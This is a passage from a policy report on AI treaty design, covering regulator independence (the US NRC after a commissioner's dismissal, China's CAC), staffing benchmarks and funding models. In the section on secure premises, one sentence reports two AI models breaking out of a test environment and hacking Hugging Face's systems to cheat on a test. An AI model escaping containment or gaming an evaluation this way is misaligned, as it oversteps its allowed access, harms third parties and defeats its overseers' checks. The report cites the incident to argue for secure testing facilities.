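Congress can still limit a president's influence over a regulator in several ways. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, which Congress could extend to more junior posts, and general procedural rules, whose legitimacy the Supreme Court has never questioned. Congress could also require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a simple majority of votes. It could take powers back from an agency or divide them among several agencies, although Justice Gorsuch expects presidents to veto any law that reduces their control.

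The value of quorum and voting rules depends on what happens when the regulator cannot act. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes to license a release, and no more than three members may belong to one party. At least one member from outside the president's party must then agree to each license. Dismissing the dissenters would gain the president nothing if the law still required four votes, because the remaining members could not license anything.

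The same rule would do harm if developers could release models without permission, because the commission would need four votes to halt a dangerous model and the president could disable the commission by leaving seats empty. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers, lost its quorum after the president dismissed a member in January 2025 and could not decide cases for most of that year. Quorum and supermajority rules therefore suit a licensing system much better than a supervisory one. Even in a licensing system, the Congressional Research Service warns, an agency may lose the ability to act quickly, or at all. Long delays for harmless models would also increase the pressure to abolish the system.

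### The US nuclear regulator since 2025

The United States relies on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to meet its duty under Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The White House began directing the NRC more closely well before *Slaughter*. An executive order in February 2025 introduced the review of the NRC's rules described above, and another in May set deadlines for licensing decisions.

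On 13 June 2025 the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) whose term ran until 2029, without giving a reason. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reports that he was the first NRC commissioner to be fired and that he had spoken out about the agency's independence. It also quotes meeting records in which an official named Cohen, later the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy, told attendees to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do".

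The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, prepared for peer review by other governments under the convention, was complete in August 2025, two months after the dismissal. The report states that commissioners "may only be removed for" the three grounds in the statute. That describes the statute accurately, but the president had just acted as if it did not bind him. The chapter on Article 8 does not mention Hanson. It describes the February order and adds only that the NRC was "currently evaluating" it.

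The parties met in Vienna in April 2026, before the Supreme Court's ruling. The public record does not show any of them challenging the American account. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) counts 5,481 written questions among the parties but does not single out the United States. It mentions regulatory independence once, in a passage about the need for stable funding. The parties discussed each country's report in separate groups, so somebody may have raised the matter there. As of July 2026, the NRC's web page for these documents, *The United States of America National Report*, had no American answers to questions about the tenth report.

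The groups also agree on their findings about each country by consensus, which makes blunt criticism of a powerful member unlikely. So the convention gave other states a chance to ask about the dismissal, but it does not seem to have led to a public answer.

### Critics and defenders of the changes

In *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator*, three former NRC chairs (Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve, 2025) call mixing promotion with safety "a recipe for corner-cutting at best and catastrophe at worst". They object that the new deadlines apply even to designs whose safety problems nobody has yet evaluated. They also argue that reform was already under way, since the NRC had recently issued construction permits for advanced reactors ahead of schedule.

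*The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private discussion among former commissioners and senior staff. One participant explained how White House review could work in practice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's vote on a rule used to be final, but the White House can now return a rule with changes. The chair might then have to negotiate a compromise and ask the other commissioners to accept it, without the public seeing the argument. By law a majority must still agree, but the participant was unsure what would happen if it refused.

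Another participant said that Hanson's removal had a chilling effect throughout the agency. The EU court raised a similar concern in the German case, that officials may comply before anyone gives an order.

The NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, rejects the criticism. He told Congress in April that the administration was not attacking the agency (Portuondo 2026, *'Not under attack'*). In June, he said the NRC agreed with the administration about faster licensing but was not compromising safety (Acharya 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*). A regulator can sincerely believe that it has been too slow, so its agreement doesn't prove that it was pressured. But once the president can dismiss commissioners at will, outsiders can't easily tell sincere agreement from caution.

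In *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, the most detailed defence of outside influence, Stein argues that the NRC was never wholly independent. Presidents have chosen commissioners with policy goals in mind and had to approve the agency's budget, while Congress has influenced it through oversight and legislation. Stein adds that independence can protect poor performance. Since 2019 the commissioners have taken 270 days on average to vote on matters from their staff, against an internal standard of 18 to 60 days, and no president has removed anyone for the delays.

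This criticism of the NRC is fair, but it does not justify the dismissal. The statute already allowed removal for inefficiency or neglect of duty, so a president who thought Hanson guilty of either could have said so and presented evidence. A duty to give reasons would not have protected a slow commissioner from a well-founded complaint.

Stein also emphasises checks inside the agency, especially its professional staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who review licence applications. Both have since come under strain. More than 500 people left the agency in 2025, including its executive director for operations and its general counsel, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. Greenwald's figure is lower. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee's reviews on new or especially important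 safety issues. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the change helps the agency meet the deadlines in the president's order. The committee's chair supports the change.

The NRC has also approved cuts of about 38 percent in the resources for safety inspections and 50 percent for security inspections, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticises a related decision to phase out the simulated attacks that the NRC itself runs on power plants.

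None of this shows that political pressure has made a reactor unsafe. Burns and colleagues warn about future consequences, and one participant in the discussion that Bowen and Ponangi summarise saw no immediate safety problem. The NRC's internal records would provide better evidence. In a September 2026 letter, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the House and Senate subcommittees that oversee the NRC's budget, requested the commissioners' vote sheets, formal objections from staff and the safety committee's letters on 27 sets of rule changes (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). An AI treaty could require a regulator to keep such records and open them to reviewers.

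The case also exposes gaps in Article 8, which does not address dismissal or specify whether a president's own office counts as a body "concerned with the promotion" of nuclear energy. A critical government could argue that it does, because the White House wants more reactors and now reviews the safety rules. The United States could reply that the Energy Department still has no vote at the NRC. *Significant legal developments concerning "independent" regulatory agencies in the United States*, an article published in the Nuclear Energy Agency's law journal before *Slaughter*, warned that losing the protection from dismissal could make the NRC look like a political or promotional actor, but did not claim that this would breach the convention.

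A government can also bypass a regulator without interfering with it. The May 2025 orders allow companies to build reactors on land belonging to the Energy and Defense Departments without NRC review. A government could similarly let a frontier developer train a model at a military site, outside the AI regulator's authority, and then sell it commercially. The treaty should give the regulator authority over any model that a company intends to sell, wherever the company trains it.

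### China's AI regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of AI services for the public. Companies must register their algorithms with it and pass a security assessment before they launch generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The CAC and the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping are one organisation with two names. The CAC issued the 2023 rules on generative AI jointly with six other agencies, including the state planning and industry ministries, which also promote the technology.

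In China, a ban on government instructions would miss the most important source of control, the Communist Party. The constitution already protects courts from interference by administrative bodies, organisations and individuals, yet the party still supervises judges. A new law could give the AI regulator the same protection without much reducing the party's control over it.

The CAC can still be tough on companies. In July 2021 it ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app, days after Didi sold shares in New York, and a year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan. A regulator with the leadership's support may find it easier to confront a powerful company than many independent agencies do. Other countries should worry most about a risky model that the leadership itself wants, because the CAC could not refuse it.

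A ban on local interference could still help in China, where cities and provinces compete for AI companies, by making it easier for the national regulator to resist local pressure. China might also accept an arrangement like the one it has for nuclear safety. The head of its nuclear regulator is also a vice minister of ecology and environment, so the regulator is part of the government but not part of a ministry that builds reactors. GMT8 Press' *The Chinese national report received high praise from all parties* (2026) describes a very favourable reception at the Convention on Nuclear Safety's April meeting, but the convention's summary contains no such praise and lists China among eleven parties that submitted their reports late.

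Other one-party states would raise the same problem. Their laws can separate a regulator from ministries and companies, but not from the party, so other treaty members would have to rely more on repeated tests of models and on the regulator's record of refusals.

### Four ways to write the duty

Negotiators could choose among four approaches.

| Clause | United States | China | What it gives up |
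|---|---|---|---|
| Name the safeguards, such as fixed terms and limits on dismissal | Could not protect commissioners who issue orders | Could pass the laws while the party kept control | American membership, or honest compliance |
| Require a result: no government direction in individual cases | Could accept the words, but presidents could still dismiss commissioners | Could accept the words and deny any direction | A clear test, because private pressure leaves little evidence |
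| Name the safeguards but allow equivalent ones | Could offer voting rules, court review and a protected testing panel | Could offer separation from ministries and access for foreign testers | A common standard, since somebody must judge what is equivalent |
| Require publication of every government instruction | Could comply by law | Could publish ministers' orders, but would probably withhold the party's | Prevention, because the government may still give the order |

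The first approach is the easiest to check, and it would suit most European states. But its drawbacks are too great for a treaty that needs the United States. Making the clause optional for the main host states would not solve the problem, because their regulators are the ones whose independence matters most to everyone else.

Nearly every government could sign a treaty that required the regulator to be free from government direction but didn't specify any safeguards. The NRC's report to the other parties to the nuclear treaty suggests how governments would describe their compliance. But to establish a breach, a reviewer would have to prove that a particular phone call changed a particular decision.

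Canadian central banking provides a good precedent for requiring governments to publish their directions. If the finance minister and the central bank's governor disagree about monetary policy, the minister can issue a written directive, but must publish it and present it to parliament. No minister is known to have used this power, probably because a public order would make the minister responsible for the result and might lead the governor to resign. A publication rule works less well where the press and parliament are weak, and it does not cover hints, promises of future jobs or threats of dismissal.

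The third approach seems best for an AI treaty, provided that states cannot bargain away every protection on the list. The treaty would set out the full European-style protections and allow a substitute only where a state's constitution prevents one of them, not where a government simply dislikes a protection such as fixed terms. The state would have to explain how its substitute guards against the same pressure.

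Every state, including the United States, could still accept a short list of minimum rules. The government would put any instruction about a particular model in writing and publish it, after a short delay if needed to protect security secrets. If it dismissed the regulator's head or abolished the post, it would tell the other parties why within days. A halt would stay in force after a dismissal until the regulator had reviewed the evidence again and published reasons for lifting it. A president could still appoint a more compliant successor, but the successor would have to defend the release in writing, and a court could examine the explanation.

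Equivalence also has a serious weakness, because a powerful state can approve its own substitute if the parties judge substitutes by consensus. The parties would need a panel of outside experts, or at least a vote that excludes the state concerned. The United States and China might both refuse that condition. The treaty would then have to rely on the minimum rules, which would expose interference more often than they prevented it.

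## Defining adequate staff and technical skill

A regulator protected from dismissals and political orders still cannot judge a frontier model if nobody on its staff knows how to test one. Treaties usually address this problem with a single adjective. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires "adequate" resources, as does Article 70 of the EU AI Act, and the main treaty on labour inspection requires a "sufficient" number of inspectors.

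A word like "adequate" does little to settle what staff a regulator needs. When the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, the unit of its AI Office that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Critics want several times as many, and nothing in the EU AI Act shows whether 36 is enough.

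A drafter can define "adequate" more firmly by setting a minimum number of staff or a ratio of staff to what they supervise, by calculating the workload, or by testing whether the regulator can do its job.

### Why "adequate" is hard to enforce

A reviewer who thinks a regulator is too small has to say how many staff would be enough. That depends on how many models developers release, how thorough each test should be and what the regulator's legal duties are. The government usually knows more about these things than the reviewer, and it can reduce the number needed by writing lighter rules. The regulator's record is little help either, because a regulator with too few testers will find fewer dangerous models and so may appear to supervise a safer industry than a well-staffed regulator does.

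The AI Act's reporting duty helps only a little. The first reports on money and staff under Article 70(6) were due on 2 August 2025, but many governments had not yet named the authorities whose staff they had to count. The article, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, also sets no common format, so one government could count everyone at its telecoms regulator while another counted only the people who work full time on AI.

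Article 70(6) also does not require anyone to publish the reports, so a government could admit to a serious shortage of testers without its voters hearing of it. The next reports are due in August 2027. An AI treaty should require staffing figures to be published in a standard form that lists filled and vacant posts separately and breaks them down by skill.

### Fixed minimums

A clause requiring "at least 20 technical staff" would be easy to check. But the number would be too high for a country whose companies only resell foreign models, and too low for one with several frontier developers. A finance minister could also treat the minimum as a target and refuse to fund more than 20 posts.

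Staffing minimums work better for a task that takes about the same effort everywhere. For example, the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each power plant. For AI, the equivalent might be an incident desk that developers can reach at any hour. Keeping one person at the desk for all 168 hours of the week takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or about five with allowance for leave and illness, even if hardly anyone calls.

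### What labour inspection shows about ratios

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, has long experience with staffing ratios. Article 10 of its 1947 *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce* requires the number of inspectors to be sufficient for them to do their work effectively. The ILO's *Strategies and practice for labour inspection* (2006), a paper for its governing body, acknowledges that "sufficient" has no official definition, because each country gives its inspectors different priorities.

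ILO advisers therefore used rough benchmarks of one inspector per 10,000 workers in industrial market economies, 15,000 in industrialising economies, 20,000 in transition economies and 40,000 in less developed countries. The 2006 paper defended the ratio as the only indicator that allowed international comparison and reported that many countries fell short.

*Huge fall in labour inspections raises Covid risk*, a 2021 analysis of ILO data by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), found that more than a third of European countries missed the benchmark of one labour inspector per 10,000 workers. Worldwide, the number of inspectors fell between 2009 and 2022 while employment rose, according to Euronews (2025). In an extreme case, Kyrgyzstan had 28 inspectors for about three million workers, or one per 107,000, which the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, noted with concern. Even the loosest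 benchmark would require 75. Because of the shortage, Kyrgyz inspectors did not check for forced labour or human trafficking.

A ratio can therefore reveal a gross shortage, but it is a poor guide to whether a country has enough inspectors. According to the ETUC, the number of inspectors in the EU fell by 7 percent after 2010, while the number of inspections fell by 18 percent. In Portugal, the number of inspectors fell by 21 percent and the number of inspections by 55 percent. Headcount alone would have understated the decline in inspections by more than half in both cases. Inspectors' duties also differ between countries. Customs officers check the minimum wage in Germany, whereas French labour inspectors cover most of the labour code, so the two countries' headcounts are not directly comparable.

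More seriously, the benchmarks are loosest for the poorest countries. Work is no safer there, so the numbers must partly reflect what governments could afford. If an AI treaty copied this approach, a regulator would count as adequate because its government was poor.

The ILO has since abandoned the ratio as a standard. Its *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2022) warn that a ratio based only on the number of workers "should not be used as a benchmark". They tell governments to consider the inspectorate's functions, the number and type of workplaces, the complexity of the law, the available equipment and the practical conditions of a visit. For instance, an inspector who cannot claim travel expenses will rarely visit a distant workplace but still counts fully in the ratio.

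It is unclear what measure an AI regulator's staffing should be proportional to. The number of people developers employ doesn't work well, since a developer with 300 employees might train a model as dangerous as one from a company with 5,000. Counting models doesn't work well either, since a company may release ten minor variants of one model and a single version of another that is far more capable. The computing power used for training is a better measure of scale, but a small training run can produce a dangerous model if the developer finds a more efficient method.

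### What the work requires

The ILO's list of factors points towards defining adequate staffing by the work the staff have to do. Staff are only part of what an AI regulator needs.

| Resource | Main use | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineers | Design and run tests of dangerous capabilities | The regulator relies on the developer's conclusions |
| Security specialists | Check protection against theft, and contain models during tests | Criminals steal a model that the regulator thought was under control |
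| Specialists in particular dangers, such as biology | Judge whether a model's advice would really work | Testers mistake a convincing error for a threat, or the reverse |
| Lawyers and investigators | Gather evidence and write orders that survive in court | The developer wins on a point of procedure |
| Computing power | Run many trials of a model | The regulator tests too little, or depends on the developer's computers |
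| Secure premises | Protect models, trade secrets and dangerous results | Developers have a good reason to refuse access |
| Deep model access | Examine the model behind its public interface | The regulator sees only what a customer would see |

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment call, illustrates the range of skills needed. It lists ten kinds of technology specialist, including experts in model evaluation, cybersecurity, computing hardware, auditing and economic forecasting. It also advertises for lawyers with experience of investigations, paralegals to manage evidence, and operations staff to notice when a company misses a deadline. These people can't easily replace one another, so a regulator with 40 lawyers and no evaluation engineers might meet a headcount target but could not test a model.

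The treaty needs to define deep access precisely, because "access to the model" could mean an ordinary customer account. Testers may need a version without the filters that block harmful requests, since a thief or a skilled user might remove them. They may also need to read records of the model's reasoning and train it further to check for abilities it does not normally show. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the AI Office can now demand access through a software interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation.

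Secure premises matter partly because a test can cause harm. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on the test. A regulator repeating that test on less secure equipment could cause the same kind of accident. A small regulator may therefore do better to use another public body's secure laboratory, as long as the developer doesn't control it.

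Article 9 of Convention 81 requires states to involve qualified specialists in inspection, including specialists in medicine, engineering, electricity and chemistry. The 2022 guidelines recommend employing such experts directly. An AI treaty could follow this precedent by naming its own specialities. It should require at least enough permanent experts to design a test and interpret its results.

### Calculating the workload

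A workload calculation multiplies the number of tasks by the number of days each one takes, then divides by the days one person works in a year. Suppose a national regulator supervises a few frontier developers and expects the following work.

| Task | Number a year | Person-days each | Total person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model assessments | 12 | 150 | 1,800 |
| Inspections | 8 | 40 | 320 |
| Incident reports | 60 | 5 | 300 |
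| Total | | | 2,420 |

An assessment of 150 person-days could mean five people working for six weeks. If each employee has 200 working days a year after leave, training and illness, the regulator needs 2,420 person-days ÷ 200 = 12.1 people for these tasks. Adding 50% for managers, legal work and technical support gives about 18 staff. These inputs are illustrative because no regulator has a long record of such work.

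The result depends heavily on how long each assessment is assumed to take. If each takes 300 person-days, the total rises to 4,220 person-days and the regulator needs about 32 staff. If the number of incident reports doubles instead, it needs only about 20. A government that wanted a small regulator could assume 75 person-days per assessment and arrive at 11 staff. A reviewer should therefore spend most of their time checking this assumption, and ask to see the records of past assessments.

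An annual average also hides busy periods. Rival developers often release models close together, and three assessments in the same month would take 450 person-days. One person works about 17 days a month, so the regulator would need about 27 people for those assessments alone. It could delay a release until its testers were free, but developers and ministers would press it to cut the test short. A regulator with 18 people would need outside experts on call or help from another country.

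Even with these faults, the calculation gives a reviewer much more to examine than the word "adequate". The government has to state how many models it expects, how thoroughly the regulator will test them and how much of the work it will leave undone, and other states can challenge any of those figures.

### Current staff, budgets and pay

Published figures for the size of the EU AI Office's safety unit vary. Earlier in 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, mostly with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan's figure for the unit in late July was 36. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a September *New York Times* report that put it at about 40. Staff turnover or disagreement about who belongs to the unit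 could explain the differences.

Far fewer than the total of 140 work as supervisors, because the office also promotes AI innovation. Around the start of enforcement, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A panel of 60 independent scientists, who are not permanent staff, supports them.

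Under the worked example's assumptions, 36 people could carry out about 28 full assessments a year while also handling inspections and incident reports. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from autumn 2025, counted 27 signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Assessing each of them once a year would occupy about 35 of the 36 staff. Many signatories do not build frontier models, so the unit could skip some of them, but it also has duties that the example leaves out. One is reading the answers to formal requests for information, the first of which the office sent to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

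Outside estimates are much higher. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech summary, reports that eight think tanks made the same request in an open letter, and predicts that a team of 36 would act mainly on complaints. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units. These numbers may be right, but a treaty body could not adopt one without knowing how many assessments that many staff could carry out and how thorough they would be.

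*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the office was expanding by 38 people. This probably refers to the Commission's recruitment call, which estimates about 40 openings over the whole of 2027, subject to the budget. The contracts last one year at first and six at most, and an evaluator whose contract ends next year may already be thinking about a job with a developer. The ILO's guidelines, by contrast, treat permanent civil-service posts as the best protection for an inspector's independence.

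The UK AI Security Institute is far larger, although it has no regulatory powers. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures that Transformer cites. The American testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), has had much less money. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024.

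Pay is part of the difficulty in hiring. Transformer found AI Office salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. In 2025 the British institute advertised roughly £65,000 to £145,000 for most technical jobs. Australia's advertisement for an *Ai safety engineer* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) offered A$122,235 to A$172,828. Governments will not match the companies' highest salaries, so they have to recruit people who value the work enough to accept less.

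Hiring rules can make the shortage worse. The AI Office recruits only EU citizens, and its hiring procedures take several months. Some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime. The office had not filled its lead scientific adviser post nine months after applications closed. The British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles and can pay more than the usual civil-service rates. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025.

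A treaty should let AI regulators pay scarce specialists more than normal pay scales allow. The ILO's guidelines recommend paying inspectors in line with comparable civil servants, which is sensible for labour inspection but would be a mistake for AI regulation. The evidence for exemptions from normal pay scales is mixed, since Cubbin and Stern associated them with worse results in electricity regulation. But the gap between public and private pay is much wider in AI, so the electricity result is a weak reason to keep the ordinary scales.

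### Testing what the regulator can do

A regulator with the calculated number of staff may still do poor work. The ILO's *Effective enforcement of labour standards* (2026), a background paper for European employment ministers, criticises the habit of judging inspectorates by the number of inspectors, inspections or penalties. It favours judging them by whether enforcement changes how employers behave, including employers that inspectors never visit. The paper acknowledges that this is hard to measure, because employers may change their behaviour for other reasons.

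The effect of a regulator's staff and skill on safety is even harder to measure for frontier AI, because catastrophes are rare. A treaty could instead require tests of whether the regulator can do specific tasks.

The OPCW offers a useful example of how to test technical skill. Laboratories that want to analyse samples for its inspectors have to pass regular proficiency tests, in which they identify chemicals in prepared samples by a deadline. An AI treaty body could give each host state's regulator an AI model with a hidden dangerous ability and ask for a report within six weeks. The regulator would pass if it found the ability, showed how it had done so and kept the model secure. A separate exercise could test whether the regulator's lawyers could prepare an order to halt a release within 48 hours.

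Such a test would expose a regulator that existed only on paper, and it would give credit to a small team that worked efficiently. But it would be expensive to prepare, and the hidden ability would have to resemble the ones that worry experts most. A government might also assign its best people to the exercise and move them elsewhere afterwards. The treaty body should therefore set the date at short notice and compare the team that took the test with the people who worked on recent cases.

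A test also can't show whether the regulator could do the same work twelve times a year. The most reliable standard for a host state would combine the workload calculation, a periodic test, and a small fixed minimum for tasks such as the incident desk. The treaty body could still collect ratios, but only as a warning of extreme shortages.

### Keeping the figure current

Any staff number set in the treaty would probably be wrong before the treaty took effect. Assessments may take longer as models gain abilities that need testing, or less time as regulators automate more of the work. Changes in the law can matter just as much. Uuk notes that the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which left enforcement unclear in the case of the July break-in at Hugging Face. If a treaty covered that testing, the regulator might have to examine several internal versions of a model instead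 of one public version.

The main text of the treaty should therefore contain the duty to calculate and meet the workload, and an annex should contain the assumptions behind the calculation. A technical committee could revise the annex every year by a qualified majority, without countries having to ratify the treaty again. For example, the annex might set a minimum number of days for a full assessment, while each government would supply the number of models it expected.

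Regulators should also record how long each assessment takes. After two or three years, those records could replace most of the guesses. If assessments took at least a quarter longer than the annex assumed, the government would have to recalculate within three months instead of waiting for the annual revision. The committee would need to check that regulators had not saved time by skipping difficult tests.

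New duties should come with an estimate of the staff they require. The ILO's 2026 paper suggests an "enforceability test" for labour rules, which includes asking whether the authorities have the powers and resources to apply them. Under an AI treaty, a proposal to make every developer report near misses would then have to include an estimate of how many people are needed to read the reports.

Even a prompt revision helps only if the regulator can hire quickly. In autumn 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. The following year, Virkkunen still put the total at only "more than 140". A regulator that starts recruiting after a new kind of model appears could still be interviewing when the next one arrives. Its staffing plan should cover at least the next year and include a few approved posts that it can fill without further government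 approval. Guaranteeing the money for those posts is a separate problem.

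## Paying for the regulator

A government can approve every post justified by a workload calculation and then leave half of them empty by withholding the money. Ministers can weaken the regulator this way without dismissing its head or giving an improper instruction, and they can present the cut as ordinary saving. Neither the Convention on Nuclear Safety nor the EU AI Act specifies where a regulator's money should come from.

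Any source of funding gives somebody a way to put pressure on the regulator. A treaty can weaken that pressure by preventing those who pay for the regulator from deciding how much it receives.

### Six sources of money

| Source | Who could apply pressure | What a treaty could require |
|---|---|---|
| Annual state budget | Ministers or legislators, who can cut it after an unpopular decision | Enough money for the calculated workload, with the regulator's own request published beside the amount granted |
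| Protected multi-year budget | The government, when the period ends or new duties arrive | Adjustment for inflation and workload, and automatic extension if parliament misses the renewal date |
| Fees for each service | Applicants, who can postpone applications, and ministers, who can cap the fees | The same fee for an approval and a refusal, and public money to cover any shortfall |
| Levy on supervised companies | The largest payers, which can lobby for a lower rate or threaten to leave | A formula in law, collection by the tax office, and a state guarantee |
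| Fines | The regulator's own managers, who may choose cases for the money | Payment of all fines into the general treasury |
| International fund | Donor states, which can reduce their contributions or attach conditions | Contributions fixed for several years, and joint control by donors and recipients |

An annual budget lets parliament weigh AI safety against hospitals and schools, but it also lets a minister punish the regulator within 12 months. A five-year budget would outlast most disputes over a single release. But a fixed sum suits AI regulation badly because the workload can change a lot in five years. In the staffing example above, doubling the length of each model assessment raised the number of staff needed from 18 to about 32. At $250,000 each, including overheads, the extra 14 people would cost $3.5 million a year. A protected budget should therefore rise automatically whenever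 the regulator has to recalculate its workload.

A regulator funded by a fee for each service depends on when developers apply. Suppose it costs $14.5 million a year to run and carries out 12 assessments. Each assessment would have to bring in about $1.2 million, so if developers postponed three, the regulator would be about $3.6 million short. Its managers would also have a reason to neglect incident reports, which bring in no fees.

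Fines are the least suitable source of funding. The AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For a company with revenue of $6 billion, the maximum is $180 million, more than 12 years of such a regulator's budget. A regulator that kept the money would have a reason to bring the most lucrative cases, and the finance ministry might cut its regular funding in the expectation of more fines.

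### How the US nuclear regulator charges its industry

By law, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover about 100 percent of its budget, apart from some excluded activities, from applicants and licence holders. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the total budget at $971.5 million, of which industry pays $818.8 million, or 84 percent. Industry's share consists of $188.2 million in service fees, for work such as licensing and inspections, and $630.6 million in annual fees. The annual fee for each operating power reactor is $5,554,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*.

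The excluded activities cost $152.6 million. They include $13.7 million for non-profit educational institutions that are exempt from fees, $10.4 million that small companies would otherwise owe, and $14.4 million for general homeland security. An AI regulator would have similar costs that it could not fairly charge to any company, such as testing a model that a university gives away.

Congress still decides the regulator's total budget. The president signed the 2026 budget into law on 23 January 2026, nearly four months after the fiscal year began, and the regulator then set its fees to recover that amount. This protects the regulator from the companies fairly well, because a company that complains about its bill cannot shrink the budget by itself. It does not protect the regulator from Congress or the White House, which can restrict the budget even though taxpayers fund little of it.

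Hourly fees can also rise when a regulator loses staff, which can lead applicants to complain about prices. The regulator raised its standard rate from $318 to $337 an hour in 2026, although the costs behind that rate had fallen by 3.3 percent. The main reason was that it had about 121 fewer staff working directly on its main tasks, largely because of resignations. Fees for the remaining staff's hours had to cover the cost of the same offices and managers, so applicants paid more per hour.

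Politicians can use fees to hurry a regulator. The executive order of May 2025 called for fixed caps on service fees to enforce its licensing deadlines, and the caps took effect on 17 August 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects them to make costs more predictable and its work more efficient. But once a safety review reaches its cap, the applicant stops paying for further hours, so managers have a financial reason to finish. Congress has also given developers of advanced reactors a reduced hourly rate, which in effect uses the regulator's fees to promote a technology. An AI treaty should leave such subsidies to the promotional body's budget.

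Regulators in other sectors commonly charge the industries they oversee. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority gets all its money from the firms it regulates, and the Civil Aviation Authority recovers most of its costs the same way. Banking supervisors that are separate from the central bank also tend to charge the banks, while central banks that act as supervisors more often use public money.

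### Whether fees make a regulator lenient

American banking is a good comparison because federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same state-chartered banks under the same rules. The law fixes the rotation, so a bank cannot choose which supervisor comes next. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did.

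State supervisors generally rely on fees from the banks they charter, while the federal agencies in the rotation do not charge those banks for examinations. The pattern therefore fits the idea that fees encourage leniency, but does not test it directly. State supervisors also care more about the local economy and often have fewer resources, and Agarwal and colleagues found more support for those explanations than for the supervisors' self-interest.

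The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks until 2011, is a more worrying case. Fees from Washington Mutual, the largest bank it supervised, supplied 12 to 15 percent of its income. A US Senate inquiry found that the office's examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, yet the office took no public enforcement action over the bank's lending practices. The bank collapsed in September 2008. The office had also accepted Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender that changed its legal status in 2007 to leave another federal supervisor. The office's leaders already believed in light regulation, so the fees may have explained only part of its behaviour.

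Public funding does not guarantee a strict regulator either. The US Federal Aviation Administration gets most of its budget from general taxation and taxes on passengers and fuel, and Boeing does not pay it to certify aircraft. The agency still let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

The conditions attached to fees may matter as much as the fees. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration in return for review deadlines. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues later found that medicines approved just before a deadline more often had safety problems after going on sale, although the agency's own analysts disputed the result. The new caps on nuclear fees could also lead regulators to rush their reviews.

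Companies may also benefit from an adequately funded supervisor. Bisetti (2017), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, studied banks after the US Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced its remote surveillance of them. The banks' ratio of market value to book value fell by 7 percent, and they did more to inflate their reported earnings. Shareholders had apparently relied on the supervisor to keep managers honest. This is a reasonable argument for making the industry pay for supervision, though it leaves open whether industry funding makes the supervisor more lenient.

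None of this evidence is strong enough to rule out fee funding. The greatest danger seems to come from a payer that is both large and able to leave. Constellation, the biggest American nuclear operator, has about 21 reactors, so its annual fees are roughly 14 percent of what the nuclear regulator recovers through fees. Washington Mutual's share was about the same, but Constellation cannot move a reactor to a country with a more lenient regulator.

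### A levy with four payers

A frontier developer can relocate more easily than a nuclear plant, and it would pay a much larger share of its regulator's levy income. Some host states have only one such developer, which would then pay the entire levy.

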